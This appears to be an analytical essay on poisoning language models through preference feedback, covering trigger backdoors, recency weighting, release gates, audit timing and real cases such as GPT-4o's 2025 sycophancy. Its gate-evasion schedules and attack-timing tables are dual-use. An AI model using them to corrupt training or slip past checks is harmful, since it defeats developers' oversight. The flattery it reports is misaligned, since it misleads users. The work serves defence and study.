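Most studies report the poisoned share of the data, which makes attacks on large systems look difficult because even 1 per cent of a huge dataset is a lot of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes experiments that varied the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

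They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. Their fitted equation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct implies that an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size they tried.

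Hillel and colleagues saw something similar with user feedback. After training on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the clean model.

Theory seems to suggest the opposite. The ICML paper summarises the analysis by Nika and colleagues as showing that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If so, ten times as much honest data would require ten times as much poison.

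The two results are compatible if the clean data contradicted the attacker in one case but not in the other. In the ICML paper's formula, the required number of reversals depends on g, the pull of the honest data away from the target model. If the target is a flattering model, doubling the honest labels that favour candour roughly doubles g, but adding honest labels about arithmetic barely changes it, provided the target model does arithmetic as before. This reading goes beyond what the paper states, but it fits the trigger experiments, where the additional clean examples never contained the trigger and so never showed the model a different response to it.

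Experiments on removing the German-switching trigger support this explanation. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent. These examples directly opposed the switch to German. In the separate test with Llama, it took about 100,000 examples of ordinary clean data to bring the success rate of the trigger for harmful answers close to zero. The models and attacks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the relevance of the data apparently mattered more than the amount.

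### How much does discounting old data help the attacker?

At γ = 0.95, the weight formula gives the newest of 100 rounds 5 per cent of the total weight, instead of 1 per cent under equal weighting. If Fu and colleagues' curve depended on the poisoned share of the weight, the discount would increase Tesla's frequency from 0.25 to 79 per cent for an attacker who controlled that round. If the curve depended on the number of fresh poisoned pairs, the discount would leave the frequency at 0.25 per cent. Their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because they kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with the share.

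For a narrow claim or a trigger, the second possibility is more plausible. If old clean data did little to dilute the poison at full weight, reducing its weight removes little protection. The discount may even hinder a patient attacker. Someone who adds 10 hostile labels per round will have added 1,000 after 100 rounds, but at γ = 0.95 those labels together weigh only as much as 199 new ones.

The first possibility is more plausible for a value that honest users also rate. If honest opinion had stayed the same throughout, discounting 100 equal rounds at γ = 0.95 would reduce the honest pull g in the ICML paper's formula to about a fifth of its undiscounted size. The minimum number of reversals among the newest labels would also fall to about a fifth, which matches the weight formula. The attacker would therefore get the full benefit of the discount on the values that honest labels had protected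 most.

Adding up weights can exaggerate the benefit, because one example with a large weight does not always have as much effect as several with small weights. In the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 made each training step much larger. If only the total size of the steps mattered, the number of poisoned examples required for 80 per cent success would have fallen from 90 to about 6, but it fell only to 20. The comparison is imperfect because the change also enlarged the steps from clean examples. But in a separate test, when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model also needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

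The closest evidence on recency comes from experiments on the order of training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned with poisoned examples placed at the start, at the end or evenly throughout. Spreading them evenly worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well once there were at least 100, while putting them at the start mostly failed because later clean training removed the behaviour they had taught.

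In one comparison with only 20 poisoned examples, the result reversed: poison placed at the start of training worked, but poison placed at the end did not. The researchers infer that clean fine-tuning had made the model harder to change, but they have no good explanation for this. Late poison also did much worse when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, because each late example then changed the model very little. The order of the training examples can therefore strengthen or weaken the advantage of a recent label.

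In another test, old clean data gave no protection. The test used three versions of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, the last of which had already trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. The researchers gave each version the same poisoned batches at the same learning rate, and all three learned the behaviour after about four batches. When a developer continues training an existing model without replaying old data, a long history of clean training may not make it any harder to teach the model something new.

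Poisoning recent data could also teach a model to misbehave only when the prompt gives a recent date. Fu and colleagues added the current year to every prompt and poisoned only the examples dated 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and 27 to 32 for prompts dated 2024 to 2027. The bad behaviour therefore extended to 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in the training data. All the examples from 2024 and 2025 were hostile, which would be unusual in general feedback but less so on a subject that few people rate. If a chatbot's prompts include the date, a poisoning campaign that begins this year could create a date trigger by accident.

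### Is any of this value poisoning?

Most of these attacks change a fact, a brand mention or a response to a trigger, not the model's general priorities. Among those who added preference pairs, Baumgärtner and colleagues came closest to changing general priorities, because they changed the model's tone towards a target across ordinary held-out prompts. But warmth towards a soft-drink company is much narrower than a preference for flattery over candour.

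Wang and colleagues produced a broader change, since length affects answers on every subject. Their attack also made the model slightly less safe. Some loss of safety was to be expected, because every label they reversed was a judgement about harm, so the poisoned data directly rewarded some of the more harmful answers. The loss therefore doesn't show that a narrow change spread to a wider value.

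The attacks without a trigger by Pathmanathan and colleagues targeted harmlessness, which is a value. They reversed as much as a quarter or half of the labels in a dataset where the remaining honest labels all concerned that same value and so opposed the poisoned ones. Such opposition would make the share of poisoned labels matter more than their number.

Fu and colleagues also tried to damage four broad qualities by reversing 5 per cent of the pairs in another dataset and adding a trigger. The table gives the range of damage across the 22 models, in points on the scale of a separate reward model. On that scale, two models in the test with dated prompts scored about 63 for helpfulness and 71 for truthfulness when the prompt gave a year before 2024.

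| Quality under attack | Fall in score when the trigger was present |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21 to 58 |
| Following instructions | 15 to 48 |
| Truthfulness | 2 to 20 |
| Honesty | 0.2 to 12 |

The small falls in honesty and truthfulness are mildly reassuring for a value like candour. They may be small because the two answers in a typical pair differ less in honesty than in helpfulness, so reversing the label has less effect on the model's honesty. That would fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding about pairs whose answers express similar values. Without the trigger, the scores usually moved by less than 2 points, so these attacks barely changed the models' ordinary behaviour.

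Liu and colleagues' study of opinion mixtures did not involve an attacker, but it remains more direct evidence than the attack studies that a change in values can spread to new questions. In one of the attack studies, Hillel and colleagues checked for side effects with a general knowledge test, which would not detect a change in candour or political leaning.

The experiments suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough to implant a trigger or a narrow preference, while changing a value that honest labels support may take tens of per cent of the relevant data. Flattery could take less poisoned data than that range suggests, because models already flatter users and Baumgärtner and colleagues found positive tones easier to instil than negative ones. But none of these attacks was designed to make a model flatter its users.

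None of the poisoning experiments described here used a discount factor or a sliding window. Son and colleagues tested discounted preference training, but without an attacker. The lack of a direct test is the main gap in the evidence, because the estimates of how much a discount helps an attacker come from formulas and from experiments on other kinds of training.

A small model would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could divide a preference dataset into 100 rounds, add the same hostile labels to either early or late rounds, and train with γ at 1 and at 0.95. They could then repeat the test, varying first the amount of honest feedback on the same value and then the amount of unrelated feedback, to separate the effect of the number of hostile labels from the effect of their share. To test for value poisoning, they would need to measure candour in open-ended answers to prompts unlike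 any in the poisoned data.

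## Is a gradual attack or a sudden one the greater danger?

*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, warns that people who game thumbs-up ratings could gradually shift a model's behaviour without breaking into a company's systems. A sudden attack needs fewer labels but is easier to notice. Which is more dangerous depends mainly on what the developer checks and how often, relative to how often the model changes.

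### A gate that compares each release with the last

Suppose 80 per cent of honest raters prefer answer A, the candid haiku reply, and the honest history is much longer than 100 rounds. Every round has the same number of labels and γ is 0.95, so the newest round carries 5 per cent of the weight. The developer tracks A's share of the weighted labels, and a release gate blocks any update that moves this share by more than 3 percentage points from the previous release.

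An attacker who supplies every new label cuts A's share from 80 to 76 per cent in one round, and the gate blocks the update. An attacker who supplies half the labels reduces A's share of the new ones to 40 per cent. After t rounds, its share of the weight is

40% + 40% · 0.95^t

A's share is 78 per cent after the first round and 76.1 per cent after the second. Each drop is smaller than the one before, so the gate never blocks an update, and A loses its majority in round 28.

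An attacker who knows the gate's limit can go much faster. They start with 75 per cent of the labels, which moves A's share by exactly 3 points, and raise that percentage a little each round. Once A is below 60 per cent, even full control of the labels moves it by less than 3 points, because one round can remove at most a twentieth of A's remaining share. This attack takes 11 rounds, only one more than without the gate.

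| Attacker's share of new labels | Rounds to flip | Labels used, in rounds' worth | Largest move in one release | Time with weekly updates | Time with five-hour updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 4.0 points | 10 weeks | 2.1 days |
| 75%, rising to 100% | 11 | 10 | 3.0 points | 11 weeks | 2.3 days |
| 50% for 14 rounds, then 100% | 18 | 11 | 3.0 points | 18 weeks | 3.8 days |
| 50% | 28 | 14 | 2.0 points | 28 weeks | 5.8 days |
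| 40% | 55 | 22 | 1.6 points | 55 weeks | 11.5 days |

The gate stops only the attack in the first row. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's gate as a guard against a version that is worse than the previous one, and small steps can pass that kind of comparison.

If the gate instead compares each update with a fixed launch version, it catches the half-share attack in round 2, when A is 3.9 points down. But it would also block an honest change of the same size. If opinion moved only from 80 to 76 per cent and stayed there, the gate would block updates from round 28 until the developer chose a new baseline. Each new baseline would let a gradual attacker lower A by another 3 points.

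Blocking an update also doesn't remove the hostile labels. If they stay in the dataset after one round that the attacker fully controls, A's share remains more than 3 points below the last release for another five honest rounds. A single burst can therefore block six releases in a row, which might be all a saboteur wants.

It also matters whether the gate measures the labels or the model's answers. With β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the language model gives the candid reply almost every time until the labels are nearly even. A 3-point limit on the model's answers would block the sudden attack in round 7 and the half-share attack in round 20. Both blocks would come before the flip, but only after most of the change in the labels had happened.

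### What each schedule costs the attacker

In the table, the attacker's labels replace honest ones. If the attacker instead adds labels to the usual honest ones, flipping the preference in one round takes about 12 rounds' worth of extra labels. An attack spread evenly over 28 rounds takes about 22 rounds' worth in total.

The burst needs fewer poisoned labels, but it multiplies that round's feedback on the subject by 13, and the labels arrive close together. The slower campaign raises the volume of feedback by about 80 per cent, which a news story might also do. The difference in the number of labels needed may also be smaller in practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that attacks needed more poisoned samples when these were concentrated in fewer training steps.

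The gradual attacker's main difficulty is keeping a large share for a long time. With weekly updates, an attacker with a half share must match every honest rater on the subject for more than six months. If some of the attacker's accounts lose access or honest interest in the subject grows, the attacker's share may fall to 37.5 per cent or less, and then the preference never flips.

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) found a similar plateau in a linear model that learns from a stream of labels. Under a sustained attack, the model settled at a point between the honest answer and the attacker's target. With very large batches of labels, its accuracy collapsed only when that point was more than halfway to the target.

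A steady attack also has a smaller lasting effect. An attacker with half the labels can never push A below 40 per cent, so honest raters can restore its majority within six rounds of the attack ending. If the attacker has controlled all the labels for 20 rounds, they need 11. In both cases, the model's behaviour may take longer to recover.

Some defences protect against attacks up to a certain length, however many labels the attacker adds. Wang and Feizi trained a separate classifier on each month of a collection of news headlines and combined the votes of the latest 24 to categorise each new headline. For a sizeable share of the test headlines, they proved that no attack lasting up to six to nine months would change the result. A burst would fail against such a system, but a 28-week campaign would come close to the limit. The method works for choosing between categories, but a chatbot's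 written answers are harder to combine by voting.

Hu and Duan (2026) also found rare attacks easier to stop than frequent ones in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They study a model that learns one task after another, with a penalty for moving far from its previous version. If an attacker poisons only a few tasks, however heavily, the developer can detect the poisoning by comparing the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier. In tests with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, this comparison exposed the attacks even when the model's accuracy looked stable.

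Hu and Duan prove that if the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the tasks and shifts the data in them, no method of this kind can guarantee learning the right answer in every case. The attack can look statistically the same as a legitimate change.

### One release or all of them?

An attacker who wants to influence a chatbot's answers in the week before an election needs one bad release at the right time, while an attacker who wants to make the model more flattering in general needs many. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) compared these two goals using simple classifiers that learned from a stream of 400 examples. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples.

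When only the final classifier counted, the best attacks altered examples near the end of the stream. When errors counted at every step, the attacker did better by altering early examples or spreading the changes out. Both results held when the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly. When it fell quickly, the earliest examples had the most influence, and altering them worked best whether errors counted at every step or only at the end. Attacks that ignored the order of the data did worse than the best attacks that used it.

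*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) studied a system where many devices jointly train one model, and also found that late poison did more damage to the final model. When attackers poisoned one category of images for only the first 120 of 200 rounds, later clean training corrected the damage. Poison from later rounds remained effective for perhaps 30 to 50 rounds.

### When updates come faster than audits

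A drift audit may need people to read answers and investigate changes, so a developer is unlikely to run a full one for every release. Suppose the model updates weekly and the developer audits it every quarter. By the first audit, the half-share attack has had 13 rounds, A's share is down to 61 per cent, and the auditors have 15 weeks left before the flip.

If the model updates every five hours, as Composer did, 33 updates fit between weekly audits. The half-share attack takes 28, so the auditors could find A at 80 per cent one week and in the minority the next, even though the change from each release to the next was gradual.

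Without a release gate, an attacker could also start and finish an attack between two audits. If they control 20 rounds outright, A loses its majority in the tenth and regains it 11 rounds after the attack ends. All 31 rounds take 155 hours, less than a week, and the weighted labels would favour flattery for more than four days of that time. At the next audit, A would be back in the majority, though at only about 54 per cent.

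Developers have reasons to update more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that RLHF works better when developers collect feedback on newer versions of the model at shorter intervals, but that training new models each time becomes too expensive. The paper's method instead adjusts the reward model and the language model as users' choices arrive. A developer who adopted such a method without auditing more often would give an attacker more rounds between audits.

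However, frequent updates don't have to give recent labels much weight if the developer also keeps retraining on the old data, as in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta kept 1.5 million open-source pairs in Llama 2's training mixture throughout RLHF. A one-week burst would have had to compete with all that data, at least on subjects those pairs covered.

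### Harm before the rollback

A sudden attack can succeed even if the developer notices it within days. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 shows roughly how long a response takes, although OpenAI did not attribute it to an attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on a Thursday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Most of the pre-release tests had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy.

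Users were exposed for several days, although the company reacted quickly once it saw the problem. That would be long enough to spread false financial news during a market panic. Such a short exposure is less useful to an attacker who wants a lasting change in values, because a rollback removes the change from the live model. A five-hour cycle could also help the developer, who could release a correction as quickly as a bad version.

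A sudden attack is easiest on subjects that few people rate, partly because it requires few clicks. Margiotta and colleagues found that an attacker can also move a model further when labels arrive in smaller batches. Their attacker looks at each batch as it arrives and decides how far to alter the labels. In one version of the problem, the attacker is penalised as much for altering the labels fully as for missing the target completely. The model then settles 75 per cent of the way to the target with one label per batch, about 55 per cent with ten, and 50 per cent with very large batches. This attacker can see the model's parameters and alter other people's labels, so the figures do not apply directly to chatbot feedback.

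### Mixed schedules

An attacker can combine a burst with a slower campaign. In Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments, an attack called Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective overall when every step counted towards the result. It alters a block of early examples, then spaces the remaining changes along the stream to keep the effect of the early ones from fading. In the haiku example, an attacker could flip the preference with a burst and then hold it with just over 37.5 per cent of the new labels.

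The reverse order works better against a release gate. The attacker in the third row of the table supplies half the labels until A is below 60 per cent, then supplies all of them for four rounds. This attacker flips the preference ten rounds sooner than one who stays at half, uses fewer labels in total and never triggers the gate.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested a more extreme version on an image classifier. For 1,000 updates, the classifier trained on subtly altered images that kept its accuracy within a normal range but made it highly sensitive to one later batch. That batch contained only clean images, yet training on it cut accuracy from 82 to 28 per cent in a single update. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83 to 72 per cent.

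Pang and colleagues' attacker used the model's parameters to design the images, so a chatbot user who can only click could not carry out this attack. The attacker also wanted only to break the classifier, which is easier than giving it chosen values. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to rely on accuracy checks, because the classifier passed them until the update that broke it.

### Attackers who don't know when training happens

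Most of the attackers in these studies know when the model will learn from their data, but a chatbot user usually has to guess. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and did not proactively announce the one that went wrong. If each update were one round, the half-share attack would take more than five years, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the model by then. A burst is more practical at that pace, but the attacker can't be sure it will arrive before the developer stops collecting labels for the next version.

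A mistimed burst can still affect training. At γ = 0.95, labels that arrive ten rounds too early keep 60 per cent of their original weight.

An attacker who submits labels steadily doesn't need to guess when training will happen, because some of the labels will always be recent. They can also learn from the results. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) considers an attacker who watches how earlier poison affected the model and uses this to decide what to add next. A chatbot user could do something similar by asking the same questions every day and noting when the answers change.

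In Margiotta and colleagues' tests, attackers who planned only one step ahead did about as well as those who knew all the future data, provided they had tuned their strategy first. An attacker may therefore lose little by not knowing what other users will submit, but probably loses more by not knowing the model's current state, especially when updates are slow. Composer usually receives a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if the model updates every five hours, an attacker could see how it responds to their labels several times a day. With weekly updates, seeing that many responses would take more than a month.

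## Has coordinated feedback been used against deployed systems?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a language model's preference training. But spammers have cast false votes to mislead email filters since at least 2010. OpenAI has also twice explained how a reward changed its models in ways the company did not want, without any attacker. Other groups have openly organised to corrupt AI systems by other means.

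### Spammers who vote

Webmail providers such as Gmail and Hotmail let users mark wanted messages in the junk folder as "not spam". The providers use these votes to decide how to treat similar mail. Each vote judges a single item, like a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer.

In June 2010, Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers for abusing this system. According to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), the company alleged that the group had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark its spam as legitimate. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports from the complaint that verified accounts cost as little as $15 per thousand and that a website offered to solve the puzzles that block automatic sign-ups for $2 per thousand. At $15 per thousand, a million accounts would have cost about $15,000, not counting the wages of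 the people hired to mark the spam.

Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of one defendant denied the messages were spam, arguing that many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. If Microsoft was right, those users were the fake accounts. Someone could defend a flattering chatbot the same way, by pointing to the people who had approved of its answers.

Other spammers voted through real people's accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter then treated the spam as legitimate, so the spammers could send from the same IP addresses for longer. Existing detection methods could not find these accounts. A new method, which looked for clusters of accounts, identified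 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent.

Gmail faced the same tactic several years later. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) says that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google recorded at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them succeeded or how quickly the filter learned from these reports. But false reports help a spam campaign only if they change the filter while the campaign is still running, so the spammers presumably expected a fast response.

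Not all of these attackers wanted money. In 2017, users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the standing of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein advises designers to assume that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users and content.

Webmail provides the best real-world evidence that people will supply false labels on a large scale and keep trying for years. It is weaker evidence about what those labels could do to a chatbot, because spammers write the messages they vote on, while chatbot users can vote only on the replies the model gives. Spammers may also face fewer opposing votes from honest users, because few people search their junk folders for messages to vote on.

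### What happened to Tay

Writers often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016, as an AI system that its users corrupted. It began posting racist and pro-Nazi messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe.

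Many of Tay's worst posts repeated text that users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. Other offensive posts were Tay's own replies to ordinary questions. Tay may have learned from users' messages or reused them, since Microsoft had advertised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it, but the company never published enough detail to show whether it did either.

Nothing public suggests that Tay learned from ratings, so it is poor evidence about preference training. It is better evidence of how fast a loosely organised group can find a weakness. A model on Composer's five-hour cycle would go through three updates in the roughly 16 hours Tay was online.

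### A flattering model without an attacker

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest case of ordinary feedback helping to change a deployed model's values. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the relative weights of these signals shape the final model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

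The haiku can show how this might happen, with invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores the candid reply 1 point above the flattering one, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering reply 2 points above the candid one. The combined reward gap in favour of candour is then

(weight of main signal × 1) − (weight of user ratings × 2)

If user ratings have 20 per cent of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one. Raising their weight to 40 per cent puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2. With β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, this change lowers the probability of the candid reply from 98 to 12 per cent, although no user has changed their mind or submitted a false label.

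Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's preliminary account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings contributed but were not necessarily the main cause.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback records how someone reacts just after reading an answer, and because that record can be years old, focusing on it is different from recency weighting. OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight, but neither post explains how the company weights labels by age.

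Users' approval also helped the update through its pre-release checks. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. Since the test relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward signal, it was likely to have the same bias towards agreeable answers. An attacker whose ratings reached both the training data and the test would benefit from this weakness.

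ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a coordinated group trying to make it blunter would have had to outweigh a great deal of honest feedback. Much of that feedback would have helped a group that wanted more flattery.

### Habits that start in a small part of the data

A later problem at OpenAI shows how far a rewarded habit can spread. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

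The habit then spread to responses that did not use the personality. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI explained that later training can spread a rewarded style, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as examples or preference data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data for creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that this model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

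This case is relevant to recency weighting even though no users manipulated the reward and a tendency to mention goblins is not a value. A discount factor gives new training examples full weight, so examples written by an already affected model can carry the habit into the next model.

The translation company Ciklopea's article *Lost in Translation* repeats a popular story that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users gave its answers too many thumbs-down. The mechanism is plausible, because if speakers of one language rate more harshly than others, a model can get a higher average score by answering in another language, and few other users would supply ratings to correct it. But Ciklopea gives no source and presents the story as hearsay, so it isn't evidence that this happened.

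### Rigging a public ranking

Chatbot Arena also turns votes on chatbots into public ratings. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so each vote has the same form as a preference label. The resulting ranking does not train a model by itself, but a developer might use it to decide which version to release.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes simulated attacks on this system. In the idealised version, the attacker knows which model wrote each answer. The obvious strategy is to vote for the target model whenever it appears, but if the site picks pairs at random from K models, the target appears in only 2/K of them, or 2 per cent with 100 models. When the researchers added 20,000 new votes, this strategy raised the target by an average of only 4 places.

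Strategies that also exploited comparisons between other models raised it by about 10. They work because a vote against a strong rival lowers that rival's rating, which can move the target up even if nobody has voted on the target. The attacker in the network monitor case, by contrast, did best by adding traffic only on the path they planned to flood. Preference training could resemble the ranking more closely when different prompts share an underlying value. Labels on business plans might then help an attacker who wants more flattery about poems.

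These figures are an upper limit on what rigging could achieve, and they come from an experiment, not from a campaign discovered on the site.

### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

Since January 2026, opponents of AI have organised in public to damage language models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages. AI companies' web crawlers, which collect text for training, are supposed to follow the links and pick up code full of logic errors. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says its members want to damage it.

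A person involved told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies. If so, this may matter more for preference training than the poisoned web pages do, because an employee could know how their company uses feedback and when it updates its models.

A larger group meets on a Reddit forum that *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) calls r/poison. The forum had 46,000 followers by August, seven months after it began. Members write false posts in the style of ordinary personal accounts, hoping that AI systems will treat them as fact. They claimed, for example, that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after JD Vance bit him, and the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the claim for a time. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026), which calls the forum r/poisonai,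 attributes the error partly to this coordinated effort and partly to the AI's poor handling of several sources.

The false claim probably never entered any model's training data. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, and its summaries draw on web pages it finds when someone asks a question. That would explain how a story dated 7 June could reach users by 25 June, and how a correction could remove the claim without retraining a model.

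Both campaigns target text on the web, not preference feedback, but they show that thousands of people will gather with the aim of corrupting AI and that some of them can agree on a single false story. Value poisoning would require similar agreement, because conflicting labels cancel out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as making models less reliable, which doesn't require participants to agree on what the models should say.

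A group of this size could affect training if it turned to ratings. If a tenth of the forum's followers, 4,600 people, each submitted ten judgements a week to a chatbot that updates weekly, they would add 46,000 labels to each round. The table applies this scenario to the haiku, assuming that 80 per cent of honest raters prefer candour, that there are 100 rounds of data, and that the developer removes none of the hostile labels.

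| Honest labels on the subject per week | Attacker's share of new labels | Weeks to flip at γ = 0.95 | Weeks to flip under equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 82% | 3 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 48% | 21 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 32% | never | never |

The discount makes the greatest practical difference in the second row, where it cuts the time the group would need to stay active from more than three months to three weeks. Volunteers can probably manage three weeks far more easily. If enough honest people rate a value, the group would fail at any γ.

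Reddit users could also affect preference data without using a chatbot. Stanford Human Preferences derives its labels from Reddit votes. If a developer regularly collected new votes in the same way, users could influence preference training through accounts they already have.

### Would anyone find out?

The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that none has happened. Outsiders can see that a chatbot has become more flattering, but only the developer can see which labels or rewards caused it. Even with that access, OpenAI did not find the cause of the goblins until the next model was already in training, though they were easy to spot and no one was trying to hide them.

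Attackers may also have had little reason to try. A false "not spam" vote can help a spammer within a single campaign, while someone who rates chatbot answers usually can't tell whether the developer will train on the ratings. Posting false stories online is easier, and in DuckDuckGo's case it changed an AI system's answers within about 18 days. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that poisoning works much like the efforts brands already make to influence what AI systems write about them. Companies can therefore buy such influence through web pages instead of trying to get false ratings into a model's training data.

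## Can a drift audit tell an attack from a real change in values?

A drift audit can show fairly reliably that feedback has changed. Finding out why is harder, because a group that votes for flattery and a public that has come to like flattery can produce the same labels.

Auditors can watch the labels, the accounts that submit them and the trained model's answers. The labels give the earliest warning, since the model's answers may hardly change until the labels are almost evenly split. Testing the answers also reveals changes that no rater intended, such as the flattery that followed OpenAI's new mix of reward signals. Auditors can give every version of the model the same test, for example 500 pieces of work with known flaws, and count how often it mentions the flaws. Account records can help explain a change by showing who is behind it.

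### Detecting a small, lasting change

The share of labels that favour candour varies by chance from round to round. If 80 per cent of raters prefer candour and the auditors sample 400 labels per round, the standard deviation of the share is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 400, or 2 percentage points. If the auditors check each round separately, they must ignore falls of up to perhaps 6 points to avoid constant false alarms, so they will usually miss a smaller fall that lasts.

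A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small falls over time. With a baseline of 80 per cent, it calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (80 − x_t) − k)

Here x_t is the percentage of labels that favour candour in round t, and k is an allowance for chance. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A common choice for k is half the fall that the auditors want to catch, so k = 1 suits a fall of 2 percentage points.

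If h is 8 and an attacker supplies just under 4 per cent of the labels from round 4 onwards, the expected share falls from 80 to 77 per cent.

| Round | Labels favouring candour | Fall below 80, minus the allowance | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 80% | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 78% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 76% | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 77% | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 79% | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 75% | 4 | 10 |

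The alarm comes in round 8, the fifth round of the attack, although no round was more than 5 points below the baseline.

A lower threshold catches attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. A standard approximation for normally distributed noise gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Rounds between false alarms | Rounds to detect a 1-point fall | Rounds to detect a 2-point fall | Rounds to detect a 4-point fall |
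|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 119 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 338 | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 938 | 38 | 10 | 4 |

With h at 8, honest data would trigger an alarm about every six and a half years if the model updates weekly, but every ten weeks if it updates every five hours.

This test would catch the half-share attack that passed the release gate, because it uses only the new labels, where support for candour falls from 80 to 40 per cent in the first round.

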